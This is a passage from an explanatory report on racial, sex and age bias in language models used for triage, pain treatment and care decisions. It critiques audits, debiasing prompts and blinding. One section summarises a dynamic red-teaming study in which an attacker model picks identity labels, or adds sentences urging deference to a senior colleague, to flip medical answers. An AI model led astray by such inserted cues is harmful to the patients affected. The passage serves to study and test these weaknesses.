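A flip rate of 10% would be well above the rate from ordinary inconsistency for intensive care and well below it for controlled drugs, so a single average is a poor guide to either. The prompt gave no criteria for advising caution with a controlled drug, so some of the inconsistency on that question may come from its vague wording. With only 16 cases, the figures in each row are rough estimates.

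Across six models, the overall inconsistency floor ranged from 2.5% (Qwen3 4B) to 23.7% (Phi-3 mini). These were the two smallest models of known size, so size didn't predict the floor. Neither did the developer. A council therefore can't rely on a floor measured on a different system.

Most of the instability came from a few borderline decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer all ten times for 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision. In the eating disorder experiment, race and sex also mattered most in unclear cases, so the best cases for finding bias are probably also the ones with the least consistent answers.

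Developers can make a model more consistent by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. At temperature zero, the floor fell to zero in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, and to 2.7% in the fourth. gpt-oss-20b, which ran on a commercial service, still changed 2.3% of its answers. Taking the majority answer from five runs also cut Claude Haiku 4.5's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%. But a fairness test at temperature zero doesn't show how a service behaves at the normal setting.

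### A large audit of pain treatment

American clinicians have long given minority patients less pain relief than White patients, so pain treatment is a natural place to check whether models have inherited bias. Young and Matthews (2026) did this in two linked studies in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* Their earlier audit of emergency triage, EQUITRIAGE, found flip rates from 9.9% to 43.8%. In the pain audit, they presented each case under eight identities (a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman) and compared the other seven with the White man.

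Study 1 used six short cases, such as a kidney stone and a broken thigh, and four models that anyone can download: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B, Ministral 3 14B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller. In a pilot, the case included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of answers. A copied rating can't reveal bias, so the researchers replaced the patient's rating with a description of how the patient behaved.

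They also controlled the randomness with a seed, a number that fixes a model's random choices as far as the software allows. When Gemma 3 ran the same labelled prompt with a new seed, its decision on strong opioids changed 17.9% of the time. It changed 5.7% of the time when only the identity changed, and 19.3% when both changed. Changing the identity as well as the seed therefore had little more effect than changing the seed alone. No difference between identities in Study 1 was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

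Study 2 tested 17 models, some at more than one setting, such as with step-by-step reasoning switched on, which made 24 configurations in all. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam, a very large model released in October 2026. Seventeen of the configurations also answered 50 cases that a clinician had written for Q-Pain, an existing test of bias in pain treatment. The study produced 58,080 answers and 1,386 comparisons between identities. With that many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. Twenty-five passed the usual threshold of 1 in 20, but none did after correcting for the number of comparisons.

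When Young and Matthews applied a less strict correction within each model, six differences remained statistically significant, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered Black men an opioid about ten percentage points more often than White men.

On the Q-Pain cases, a patient's treatment depended much more on the choice of model and its setup than on race or sex. Gemma 3 12B gave the White male patient the high opioid dose in 6% of answers, while Llama 3.2 3B gave it in 93%. The clinician's answer was the low dose every time. Gemma 3 gave the high dose in 31% of answers when it ran on a commercial service instead of as a compressed copy on the researchers' computer. These comparisons are loose, because the software and prompt format also differed. A fairness test alone would not show how much the model and setup matter, since a model that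 gives nearly everyone the high dose treats the groups equally.

### What the null result rules out

The audit shows that these models do not rate minority patients' or women's pain noticeably lower when they give a short structured answer. Every difference in pain ratings in Study 2 was reliably smaller than one point on the ten-point scale, which is half the change that usually counts as clinically important. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences were reliably within a quarter of a point.

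The opioid results are less conclusive. Study 1 had too few cases to exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. On the Q-Pain cases, Young and Matthews could show 229 of the 238 differences in offering an opioid to be within ten points, but only 170 to be within five. For the high dose, the figures were 222 and 118. A gap of five points would affect 50 patients in every 1,000, so a bias large enough to matter could still exist.

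The cases also left some models little room to show bias, since nine of the 17 configurations offered the White male patient an opioid at least 95% of the time. An opioid was the right answer in all 50 cases, so the audit can't show whether a model would wrongly prescribe one more often to some groups than to others.

A test that records only "yes" or "no" would have missed the difference between GPT-4o's opioid advice for the White and the Hispanic patient in the palliative care study. Young and Matthews collected one-sentence explanations but did not analyse them, so their result is weak evidence about care summaries or longer advice. They also did not test the most capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

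### Labels and names

Studies usually state a patient's race or sex outright. Young and Matthews also tried names alone, in case models had learned to answer carefully whenever a prompt mentions race. They found no bias against minority patients with either method, but using names caused a separate problem.

In Study 1, Gemma 3 seemed to rate pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men. The researchers had used two names for each group, so they could compare the other groups with each White man separately. On average, the other groups scored 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.01 higher than Todd Walsh, so most of the apparent racial pattern came from one name. The gap is small and the researchers did not test it formally, but with a single name per group they might have reported it as bias.

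Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared cues on a much larger scale in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They sent 14.8 million requests for advice about health, pay or the law to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. A name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label signalled whether the user was Black or White. For each request, the researchers measured how much the cue changed the answer from the one the model gave with no cue.

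Names changed the answers in almost the same way for Black and White users (a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match). With explicit labels, the groups differed somewhat more (0.89). But the correlation between different kinds of cue for the same group was only 0.66, so the kind of cue mattered more than the group. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues produced more favourable answers for Black users and others produced less favourable ones.

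A test that uses only names and finds no bias is weak evidence of fairness, because the names may barely have affected how the model treated race. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), which compared six kinds of cue, likewise reports stronger bias with very explicit ones. This counts against the worry that explicit labels hide bias by making a model more careful, although labels may change the direction of the bias. All six of the surviving differences in the pain audit appeared with labels, and they were in the opposite direction to the pattern seen in humans. Labels are also less realistic than the indirect cues that often reveal identity in care records, so a good test would use both.

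### When any change of wording matters

A model's output may also change just because the wording has changed, whatever the new words mean. FairMedAgent includes two controls for this. One puts an irrelevant detail, such as eye colour, where race or sex would go, and the other uses an invented nationality. A difference between real groups counts as credible only if it is larger than the effect of these controls and of rerunning the same input.

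A patient's tone can affect a model's answers more than the patient's gender does. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five models with ten physicians on triage questions, such as whether a patient could safely stay at home. They rewrote the cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the patient sound more colourful or more uncertain. GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority view in 91.7% of the original cases, slightly more than individual physicians did (90.5%). Its accuracy fell by 10 points when the patient's language became more colourful, a much larger drop than the physicians'.

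The rewriting might have changed the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same. Averaged over the four kinds of rewrite, the models' accuracy still fell, by 1.3 points (MedGemma-27B) to 14.2 points (DeepSeek-R1-32B), while the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points. The physicians' accuracy held steady partly because of how the researchers chose these cases, but that doesn't explain why the models' accuracy fell.

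### Searching for bias instead of waiting for it

A fixed test can only find bias in the attributes and cases that its designers chose. Developers can also train a model on published questions until it passes. An alternative is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Dynamic red-teaming adapts each attempt to the model's previous answer.

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, applied this to 15 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model 415 multiple-choice questions about patients, running each question five times at temperature zero and taking the majority answer. A second model, OpenAI's o3, then received the question and the answer. It selected the label most likely to change the decision, using a list of 16 that included "unhoused patient"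 and "very high income patient". The tested model then answered the altered question five times.

The new label changed the majority answer in 24.0% of cases on average. Rewriting the patient's words in another language or style had almost the same effect (23.9%), as did changing the emotional tone (24.1%). The paper's much higher figure of 81.1% comes from adding a sentence that encourages an error of judgement, such as deferring to a senior colleague. This figure shows how easily the models can be misled, but it isn't evidence that they treat social groups differently.

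The 24% figure is closer to a worst case than an average, because the attacking model chose the identity label it rated most likely to change the decision. It therefore doesn't mean that identity changes a quarter of ordinary decisions. The figure also counts changes in either direction, and some may be appropriate, since a plan to recover at home won't suit someone who has no home. Dynamic red-teaming is most useful for finding weak spots, which researchers can then test on new pairs with repeated runs.

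### The minimum test for a remedy

A remedy can reduce flips just by making a model more consistent. Suppose the council tells its model to ignore sex, and the number of flips falls from 120 to 70 per 1,000 pairs. If the floor also falls, from 90 to 40, the excess is still 30 and the instruction has probably not reduced bias. A convincing test therefore has to measure the floor with and without the remedy, among other safeguards.

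| What the test needs | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The same cases with and without the remedy, on the model and settings the service will use | The result may not apply to the real service |
| Repeated runs of both versions of every pair | A more consistent model looks like a fairer one |
| A count of flips in each direction, for each type of decision | Bias disappears among random changes or into an average |
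| Labels, several names per group and an irrelevant change such as eye colour | One unusual name, or any new wording, looks like bias |
| Unclear cases as well as clear ones, with acceptable answers agreed in advance | The model has no room to show bias, or passes by being equally wrong for everyone |
| A stated size of difference that would matter, and a correction for multiple comparisons | A small test that finds nothing passes for proof of fairness |

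Based on the simulations, about 300 cases would be enough to detect a consistent ten-point bias, though showing that a remedy had halved it would take more. Running both versions of 300 cases five times, with and without the remedy, would require 6,000 answers. This need not be expensive, since Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for 37,440 short answers from commercial services. Writing realistic cases and getting clinicians to agree on acceptable answers is likely to be harder. Bellibatlu and colleagues planned a clinician review for FairMedAgent, but when they published, only one doctor had looked at any of the draft answers. She had checked four, two of which were outside her specialty.

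## Does it help to tell a model to be fair, to reason first or to ignore identity?

These instructions sometimes help, but a prompt that helps one model can harm another. In a test on emergency records, an instruction to ignore identity reduced one model's bias against women, barely affected another's and gave a third a bias against men. Asking the models to reason step by step made all five tested agree less with human nurses. Hiding a patient's identity stops a model from reacting to the words removed, but the usual test can't show whether the model reacts to remaining clues about identity.

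### What the model receives

Suppose Mrs Hall's council asks its model how soon she needs a visit. Each strategy changes the text that the model receives.

| Strategy | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Debiasing prompt | Adds an instruction | "Judge only her needs. Ignore her age, sex, race and name." |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Adds steps to follow before answering | "List her difficulties, then the risks of waiting, then decide." |
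| Blinding | Removes identifying details | "Mrs Hall, 84, has fallen twice" becomes "This person has fallen twice" |
| Case-based prompting | Adds a similar past case and its outcome | "The model rated a man with two falls as low priority. He broke his hip a week later." |

Blinding is the only one of these methods that removes information from the prompt. With the others, the prompt still includes Mrs Hall's title and age, and the result depends on how the model responds to the added text.

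### Five models and 9,346 emergency patients

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, compared a plain prompt with the first three strategies. They built short cases from the records of a Boston emergency department, giving each patient's main complaint, vital signs, pain level and medicines. The records contain no names, so they invented a first name to suit each patient's sex and race. They then copied most cases, changing only the sex and name. For example, Keisha, a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain and rapid breathing, became DeShawn, a 59-year-old man with the same symptoms. They left 22 cases uncopied, such as those involving pregnancy or the prostate, because changing the patient's sex would make no sense. The full set had 18,714 cases, including the copies.

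Five models rated every case under each prompt at temperature zero, giving 374,275 answers. They used the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared each rating with the one that hospital staff had given the real patient. A simple percentage of matches would treat a near miss like a gross error, so they used weighted kappa:

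$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of patients whom staff placed at level $i$ and the model at level $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share that would fall there if the two sets of ratings were unrelated. Squaring the distance makes a two-level disagreement count four times as much as a one-level one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

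Each cell below gives the flip rate, directional ratio and kappa, in that order. A ratio above 1.0 means more flips left the woman with the less urgent rating.

| Model | Plain prompt | Debiasing prompt | Chain-of-thought | Blinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% / 1.34 / 0.60 | 11.7% / 1.10 / 0.60 | 11.6% / 1.00 / 0.01 | 0.5% / 1.22 / 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% / 2.15 / 0.54 | 11.3% / 2.12 / 0.51 | 57.5% / 1.35 / 0.36 | 11.9% / 1.00 / 0.45 |
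| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% / 1.11 / 0.46 | 38.1% / 0.80 / 0.42 | 46.9% / 0.86 / 0.27 | 4.8% / 0.99 / 0.42 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% / 0.92 / 0.50 | 34.3% / 1.05 / 0.43 | 46.9% / 1.04 / 0.37 | 13.5% / 0.93 / 0.46 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% / 0.92 / 0.44 | 48.9% / 0.96 / 0.37 | 63.9% / 0.90 / −0.02 | 63.5% / 0.99 / 0.21 |

The best kappa, Gemini's 0.60, shows only moderate agreement with staff. Gemini chose the same level as staff for 44% of patients and came within one level for 93%, but it gave the most urgent rating to 1.6% of cases, while staff gave it to 16.8%. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because a triage nurse can see things the model can't, such as whether a patient is pale or struggling to breathe. Kappa measures agreement with staff, who can also be biased, so it doesn't show whether a rating is right.

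With the plain prompt, DeepSeek showed the clearest bias. It rated the woman as less urgent in roughly 765 flips and the man as less urgent in 355, a ratio of 2.15. The imbalance was greatest for chest pain, where 91 flips went against women and 10 against men. Gemini's bias was weaker overall but grew with the patient's age. Its ratio was 0.91 for patients under 45 and 2.13 for those aged 65 or over, which is a concern for services that mostly look after older people.

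### A calibrated model can still be biased

DeepSeek had the strongest bias against women in the pairs, but it was one of the two fairest models when judged by calibration. Young and Matthews checked this by looking up which patients the hospital later admitted. Among the patients DeepSeek placed at level 2, the hospital admitted 58% of the women and 57% of the men. The gap was no larger than 1.3 percentage points at any level.

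Both results can be true because a modest shift barely changes calibration. Suppose a model places 1,000 women at level 2 and the hospital admits 580 of them (58%). If the model wrongly moved 40 of these women down to level 3, and 20 of the 40 needed admission, the admission rate among those left at level 2 would be 560 out of 960, or 58.3%. The rate would be almost the same, but 40 women would wait longer than they should.

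An audit of group parity would also have missed the problem. DeepSeek rated men as level 1 or 2 only 2.4 percentage points more often than women, well within the 5-point difference that the researchers had set in advance as acceptable.

### Telling the model to ignore identity

The debiasing prompt told the model to judge only clinical severity, to treat identical cases identically, and not to let age, gender, race or name influence it. With this prompt, Gemini's ratio fell from 1.34 (range of uncertainty 1.19 to 1.52) to 1.10 (0.97 to 1.24), and its agreement with staff did not decline. The ranges overlap slightly, so the true improvement could be smaller or larger.

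The instruction left Gemini's flip rate at 11.7% but made the flips more evenly balanced between women and men. A patient's name and sex could still affect how soon they were seen, though the effect was less likely to disadvantage women.

DeepSeek, which most needed correcting, hardly responded. Its ratio went from 2.15 to 2.12.

GPT-4.1-Nano got worse. Its flips rose from 9.9% to 38.1%, and its ratio went from 1.11 to 0.80, which means that more flips now went against men. The flip rate and the ratio can be combined into a single figure, the net disadvantage to women:

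$$\text{net disadvantage} = f \times \frac{r-1}{r+1}$$

where $f$ is the flip rate and $r$ the directional ratio. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1-Nano disadvantaged women in about 0.5 more pairs per 100 than it disadvantaged men. With the debiasing prompt, it disadvantaged men in about 4.2 more pairs per 100. That is almost as large as DeepSeek's original bias against women (4.4 per 100), so an instruction meant to remove bias gave a nearly even-handed model a substantial one.

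Young and Matthews suggest that the instruction backfired by drawing the model's attention to identity. The shift against men partly supports this, but most of the extra flips went in both directions. The same was true of Mistral, whose flip rate rose from 12.7% to 34.3% with hardly any change in direction. The researchers can't tell whether those flips came from greater sensitivity to identity or from ordinary inconsistency, because they did not run the same case twice with the debiasing prompt.

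### Telling the model to think about inequality

Some prompts do the opposite and ask the model to keep disadvantaged groups in mind. In *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, Mardian and Liu (2026) tested this on 47 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered 2,000 medical questions, with and without one extra sentence about equity.

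With no extra sentence, 0.7% of the models' answers included a race, income level or other attribute that the question had not mentioned. With the equity sentence, 33.1% did, and the rate rose in every model. An irrelevant sentence had no such effect and a sentence about good clinical reasoning had very little, so the increase came from the equity sentence's content, not the extra length. Rates ranged from 14% to 56% depending on how the equity sentence was worded.

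Most of these additions were harmless remarks about the population. But in 0.7% of all answers, the model invented an attribute for the patient. One question described a 40-year-old woman with a painless swelling in her neck and did not give her race. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis, a temporary inflammation of the thyroid. When prompted to account for disparities, it considered how common thyroid disease is in "Black and Hispanic women" and wrongly chose Hashimoto's thyroiditis.

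The added material changed the chosen option in 2.4% of answers, nearly always to a wrong one. Overall accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 72.0%, so other answers must have improved or some of the changed ones would have been wrong anyway. That drop is small for an exam, but an invented detail about someone's race or income could do more damage in a care record, because a later reader may assume the person told it to a social worker.

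### Asking the model to reason first

In the triage study, chain-of-thought prompting lowered agreement with staff in all five models and increased flips in four. The prompt asked the models to identify the complaint, evaluate the vital signs, consider what resources the patient would need and then choose a triage level. Prompting of this kind ought to help if bias comes from snap judgements.

DeepSeek's results also show that the directional ratio can mislead when reported alone. The ratio improved from 2.15 to 1.35, but the flip rate rose from 12.0% to 57.5%, so the net disadvantage to women roughly doubled, from 4.4 to 8.6 per 100 pairs. The gap between the shares of men and women rated level 1 or 2 also grew, from 2.4 to 7.5 percentage points.

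Young and Matthews think that listing risks one by one leads a model to treat each as a reason for more urgency. Gemini fits this description to an extreme degree, rating 93% of cases as level 1. Its directional ratio of exactly 1.00 is not evidence of fairness, because a model that sends nearly everyone to resuscitation can hardly treat women and men differently.

A fault in the test may also partly explain such a complete collapse. Young and Matthews limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the prompt asked for numbered steps with the level at the end. If an answer was cut off before the level, software searching for a number could have found the "1" of the first step. They do not report checking for this. The worry is realistic because in their later pain audit, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used all 6,000 tokens it was allowed on reasoning in 46 cases and never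 gave a complete answer. The smaller declines in Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano are harder to explain this way and are still evidence against this prompt.

Many newer models need no special prompt to reason before they answer, and the pain audit compared several of them with reasoning on and off, or at high and low effort. Reasoning changed the treatment the models chose much more than it changed any difference between groups. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered an opioid 9 to 13 percentage points less often. At high effort, OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B chose the higher dose 16 to 19 points less often than at low effort. Only one difference between groups changed by a statistically significant amount. When names signalled race, reasoning lowered DeepSeek's pain ratings for Black men by 0.2 points relative to those for White men. The audit found little bias for reasoning to remove, so it is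 better evidence of reasoning's side effects than of whether reasoning reduces bias.

### A radiology study that points the other way

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion. The researchers made eight versions of each of 286 published quiz cases, varying the patient's race or ethnicity (Asian, Black, Hispanic or White) and sex (male or female). GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then diagnosed each version from the scans or from a written description of them.

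The researchers compared three prompts. One asked for the most likely diagnosis, another told the model to repeat the process ten times and reconcile the results, and the third, a chain-of-thought prompt, added "think step by step". The plain prompt produced ten statistically significant differences in accuracy between groups, the repeated process four and the chain-of-thought prompt none. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

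Horiuchi and colleagues found 14 significant differences, but they made 288 comparisons without correcting for the number, so about 14 would be expected by chance even if the models had no bias. The uneven split between the prompts is more interesting, since chance alone should have produced about five for each. But many of the comparisons reuse the same answers, so false positives tend to cluster, which could also explain the imbalance. The differences also remained with chain-of-thought prompting. The odds of a correct diagnosis for one group relative to another ranged from 0.85 to 1.19 with the plain prompt and from 0.89 to 1.12 with chain-of-thought, where 1.0 means no difference. This is weak evidence of a benefit, and Horiuchi and colleagues describe the study as exploratory.

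The two studies also conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Horiuchi and colleagues counted how often each group received the one right diagnosis for a quiz case. The triage study counted every flip, including those that can cancel out and leave two groups with equal scores.

The tasks also differ. Listing the evidence can help narrow down a diagnosis, but when a model is rating urgency, a longer list of worries can push the rating up. The models may matter too. GPT-5 normally reasons before answering, so the instruction to "think step by step" perhaps added little, which would fit the unchanged accuracy. Deciding how soon Mrs Hall needs a visit is more like triage than a radiology quiz, so the triage result is the more relevant warning for a council.

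### What blinding removes, and what the test can't show

For the blinded condition, Young and Matthews deleted the line with the patient's name, age and sex and changed any remaining pronouns to "they". Gemini's flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, and DeepSeek's ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00. These results need careful interpretation, even though they look like the best in the study.

The two copies of each case differed only in the line giving the patient's name and sex. Without that line, Keisha's record and DeShawn's are identical, so the flips that remain after blinding can only be inconsistency, and they should fall evenly on both copies. The design therefore guaranteed DeepSeek's ratio of 1.00, apart from small chance variation, whatever biases the model has.

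The blinded condition therefore measures, though the researchers did not intend it to, how often each model changes its answer when nothing in the record differs. The rate was 0.5% for Gemini, 4.8% for GPT-4.1-Nano, 11.9% for DeepSeek, 13.5% for Mistral and 63.5% for Nemotron. It may be somewhat different for the full records, since removing the first line seems to have made Nemotron less stable. Even so, DeepSeek and Mistral changed their answers about as often when nothing differed as when the patient's name and sex did.

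That undermines one of the study's main claims. Young and Matthews had assumed that chance would explain flips in up to 5% of pairs, and because all five models exceeded this, they concluded that all five were sensitive to gender. Apart from the blinded runs, they measured repeat answers only for Gemini, where 2 of 499 changed. The conclusion holds for Gemini, since nearly all its flips were reactions to the name and sex. Neither the number nor the direction of Mistral's flips is good evidence that it is sensitive to gender. DeepSeek is biased against women, but the evidence is the lopsided direction of its flips, not their number. In the pain audit six months later, the same researchers adopted the stricter rule that flips below the floor can't be attributed to identity.

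Young and Matthews also tried removing the name and sex but keeping the age. DeepSeek's ratio fell only to 1.25, and they concluded that age accounts for the rest of the bias. This doesn't follow, because they compared each blinded record with the original, which still had its name and sex, rather than with another blinded copy. If DeepSeek rates women too low in the originals, this comparison will show that bias even if the blinded rating is fair. Two blinded copies that both said "59 years old" would be identical, so age could not have caused a difference between them.

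The equivalent results for Gemini have a further problem because the original ratings came from one commercial service and the ratings after each change came from another. Changing only the sex, changing only the name and removing both each altered 18% to 19% of ratings. These figures are so similar that the switch of service probably caused most of the differences. DeepSeek's results are more informative because all its runs used the same service. Changing the sex alone gave a ratio of 1.57, while changing the name to another of the same sex and race gave 1.02, so the stated sex, rather than the name, probably affected DeepSeek's ratings.

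Blinding can still help, because a model can't react to a word it never receives. For Gemini, it removed a real effect with little loss of agreement with staff. But the test doesn't measure the influence of proxies, the details from which a model can infer what the record no longer states. Both copies of a case contain the same proxies, so their influence cancels out when the copies are compared. Young and Matthews cite work by Ethan Zhang in which such details affected emergency triage even after explicit identifiers had been removed.

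The triage cases contained few proxies beyond the list of medicines, but a social care record contains many, such as the late husband in Mrs Hall's file. To find out whether they matter, the council would have to change them too, for example by turning the late husband into a late wife, or compare real women and men with the same needs. Deleting all the proxies would remove most of the information about Mrs Hall's life from her record.

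Blinding also removed age, which is medically relevant. Kappa fell from 0.54 to 0.45 for DeepSeek and from 0.44 to 0.21 for Nemotron, though the study can't show how much of the drop came from removing age. Leaving out Mrs Hall's age could be serious, because a fall at 84 is more dangerous than a fall at 40. A council that tries blinding should probably leave age in.

### Showing the model an earlier mistake

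Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, gave a model similar past cases as well as an instruction. They asked Qwen3-32B to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital, using data from each patient's first day. They collected about 400 of the model's mistakes on one set of patients, favouring cases where changing the patient's identity also changed a prediction by GPT-4. For each new patient, software looked for the most similar case in this collection and added it to the prompt with the correct outcome. About 30% of patients had no close enough match and got a standard prompt.

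The test covered 13,546 patients. The main measure of accuracy was the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The score rose from 0.806 with the plain prompt to 0.873 with the past cases. A fairness instruction alone lowered it slightly to 0.791, and adding step-by-step reasoning to that instruction gave 0.785.

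For fairness, the researchers compared missed deaths, meaning the share of patients who died although the model had predicted survival.

| Patients who died | Missed with plain prompt | Missed with fairness instruction | Missed with past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30.6% | 33.6% | 25.9% |
| Women | 22.3% | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| White | 25.1% | 30.9% | 25.3% |
| Black | 19.3% | 23.5% | 24.8% |
| Aged 18–59 | 14.3% | 19.1% | 17.0% |
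| Aged 60 and over | 32.3% | 35.5% | 29.6% |

The gap between men and women shrank from 8.3 percentage points to 0.3, and the gap between White and Black patients from 5.8 to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues correctly describe these as reductions of more than 90%. But the racial gap closed because the model missed more deaths among Black patients, while its results for White patients stayed the same. Part of the gap between men and women closed because the model also missed more deaths among women. Making error rates equal is not worthwhile if it only worsens results for the group that was doing better.

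The gap between older and younger patients narrowed less, from 18.0 points to 12.6, and remained the largest. The White–Asian gap grew from 0.8 to 3.1 points, but the test set had only 154 Asian patients. If they died at the average rate, about 22 of them died, and a 3-point gap among 22 people amounts to less than one person.

The reported figures are also inconsistent. Overall, the model with past cases caught 85% of deaths, so it missed 15%. Yet it missed at least 17% in every subgroup, and an overall rate can't be lower than the rate in every subgroup. The results for step-by-step reasoning conflict in a similar way. The subgroup figures, on which the fairness claim rests, are probably the ones to doubt, because the overall figures agree with one another.

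Even if they are right, the study doesn't show whether the gain came from correcting bias or from seeing a similar patient with the right answer. A fair comparison would also have tested similar cases chosen without regard to bias. In one of the published examples, the model lowered an Asian man's predicted risk of death from 55% to 45%, partly because past predictions had been too high for patients who were not White. This adjusts the prediction by race, which the plain fairness instruction forbids. Case-based prompting is a promising way to make predictions more accurate, but as a remedy for bias it needs testing on more than one model.

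### The same prompt on different models

Uneven results like those in the triage study also appear outside medicine. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested debiasing prompts on stereotypes about jobs. They gave models sentences such as one in which a doctor asks a nurse "how her day was" and asked whom the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, they measured the difference between how often a model chose it when the pronoun was male and when it was female, then averaged the sizes of these differences. A score of zero would mean that the pronoun's gender made no difference.

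Llama 3 8B had a bias score of 27.8% with no debiasing. Telling it to avoid bias lowered the score only to 25.8%. Asking it to explain possible stereotypes first, or to reconsider its answer, raised the score to between 29% and 30%. Two other methods lowered it much more. One asked the question with neutral placeholders in the sentence, then asked it again with the original words, which cut the score to 5.7%. The other stated the opposite stereotype, such as that most drummers are women, and cut the score to 9.3%. Neutral statements such as "all people are alive" made almost no difference, so the improvement did not come merely from adding text.

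Neither method worked equally well in every model. Sivakumar and colleagues calculated how closely each model's pattern of bias across occupations correlated with its pattern before any prompting. The placeholder method changed the pattern most in Llama 3 8B, where the correlation was 0.69. In Llama 3 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B, it reduced the amount of bias but left the pattern largely in place, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.95. Stating the opposite stereotype more strongly, as true of all members of an occupation instead of most, reversed the pattern in both Llama models and Mistral but not in Falcon. Reversing the pattern still leaves a model biased, as with GPT-4.1-Nano's new preference for women in triage.

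Llama 3 8B showed less bias with chain-of-thought prompting than with a plain question. The model still associated the same jobs with the same sex, though less strongly, and the overall pattern was almost unchanged (a correlation of at least 0.97).

These four models date from 2023 and 2024, and guessing whom a pronoun refers to is very different from assessing someone's care needs. The placeholder method is still worth trying in care, because it amounts to blinding a record and then restoring the details. A council could ask its model to judge urgency from a blinded record, then give it the person's age and sex and ask whether they change the judgement.

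Newer models don't respond to these instructions any more consistently. *RupeeBias* (2026) tested the sentence "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" on models giving financial guidance in India, such as salary estimates. The instruction usually reduced the differences between groups but increased them in some models, including GLM 5.1. The pain audit covers successors to some of the triage models, but it did not try a debiasing prompt or full blinding on them.

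A buyer also cannot predict the result from a model's size or specialism. Sivakumar and colleagues found that the placeholder method changed the pattern less in Llama 3 70B than in the smaller and weaker Llama 3 8B, although they suggest that models with stronger reasoning respond better to debiasing prompts. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, 2026) compared ten open models on the triage of children, changing one personal or social detail at a time. Larger models and those with medical training were not consistently less affected, and several of them showed more significant shifts than the other models.

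## Can prejudiced wording in care records be found and neutralised?

Software trained to detect judgemental wording finds most of it in notes like those it learned from, but much less in notes from another hospital. Neutralising the wording is harder. When researchers had models rewrite a judgemental note before making a decision, the models still recommended less treatment than they did from a neutral note, possibly because the judgemental note lacked facts that rewriting could not restore.

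### How a judgement enters the record

Stigmatising language is wording that casts doubt on patients or blames them. Suppose Mrs Hall's social worker writes that she "claims" she can't manage the stairs and has "refused" carers twice. A colleague might write that she "says" she can't manage the stairs and has "declined" two visits. The events are the same, but the input to a model summarising the first version also contains the doubt and blame. Removing her name, sex and age from the record would leave this wording in place.

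Medical Economics reports that Johns Hopkins researchers searched 13 million American notes, written between 2016 and 2023, for words that undermine a patient's credibility, such as "claims" and "insists". They found that clinicians were more likely to question the sincerity or competence of Black patients than of White patients. A model that didn't use race would therefore still disadvantage Black patients if it rated patients as less credible when their notes contained words like "claims".

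*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts prejudiced wording into doubt, blame and maligning (insulting or stereotyped descriptions). The examples below come from its test cases and are slightly shortened.

| Type | Loaded wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | "still has 10/10 pain" |
| Doubt | "poor effort" when testing movement | Discomfort limits the movement test |
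| Blame | "intermittently noncompliant with his diuretics" | Can't take them consistently because the pharmacy is hard to reach |
| Maligning | "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" | Has 8 to 10 pain crises a year that usually need opioids |

Some facts carry stigma however they are worded, but can still matter clinically. The third patient's legs may be swollen because of missed doses of diuretics, which are drugs that drain excess fluid. An editor can remove the word "noncompliant" but has to keep the record of missed doses. The same goes for heroin use, a psychiatric admission or a history of heavy drinking.

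Some of the neutral versions also contain more information than the loaded ones. They note that the movement hurt instead of writing "poor effort", and give a number instead of "frequently".

### Four patients and up to 21 loaded phrases

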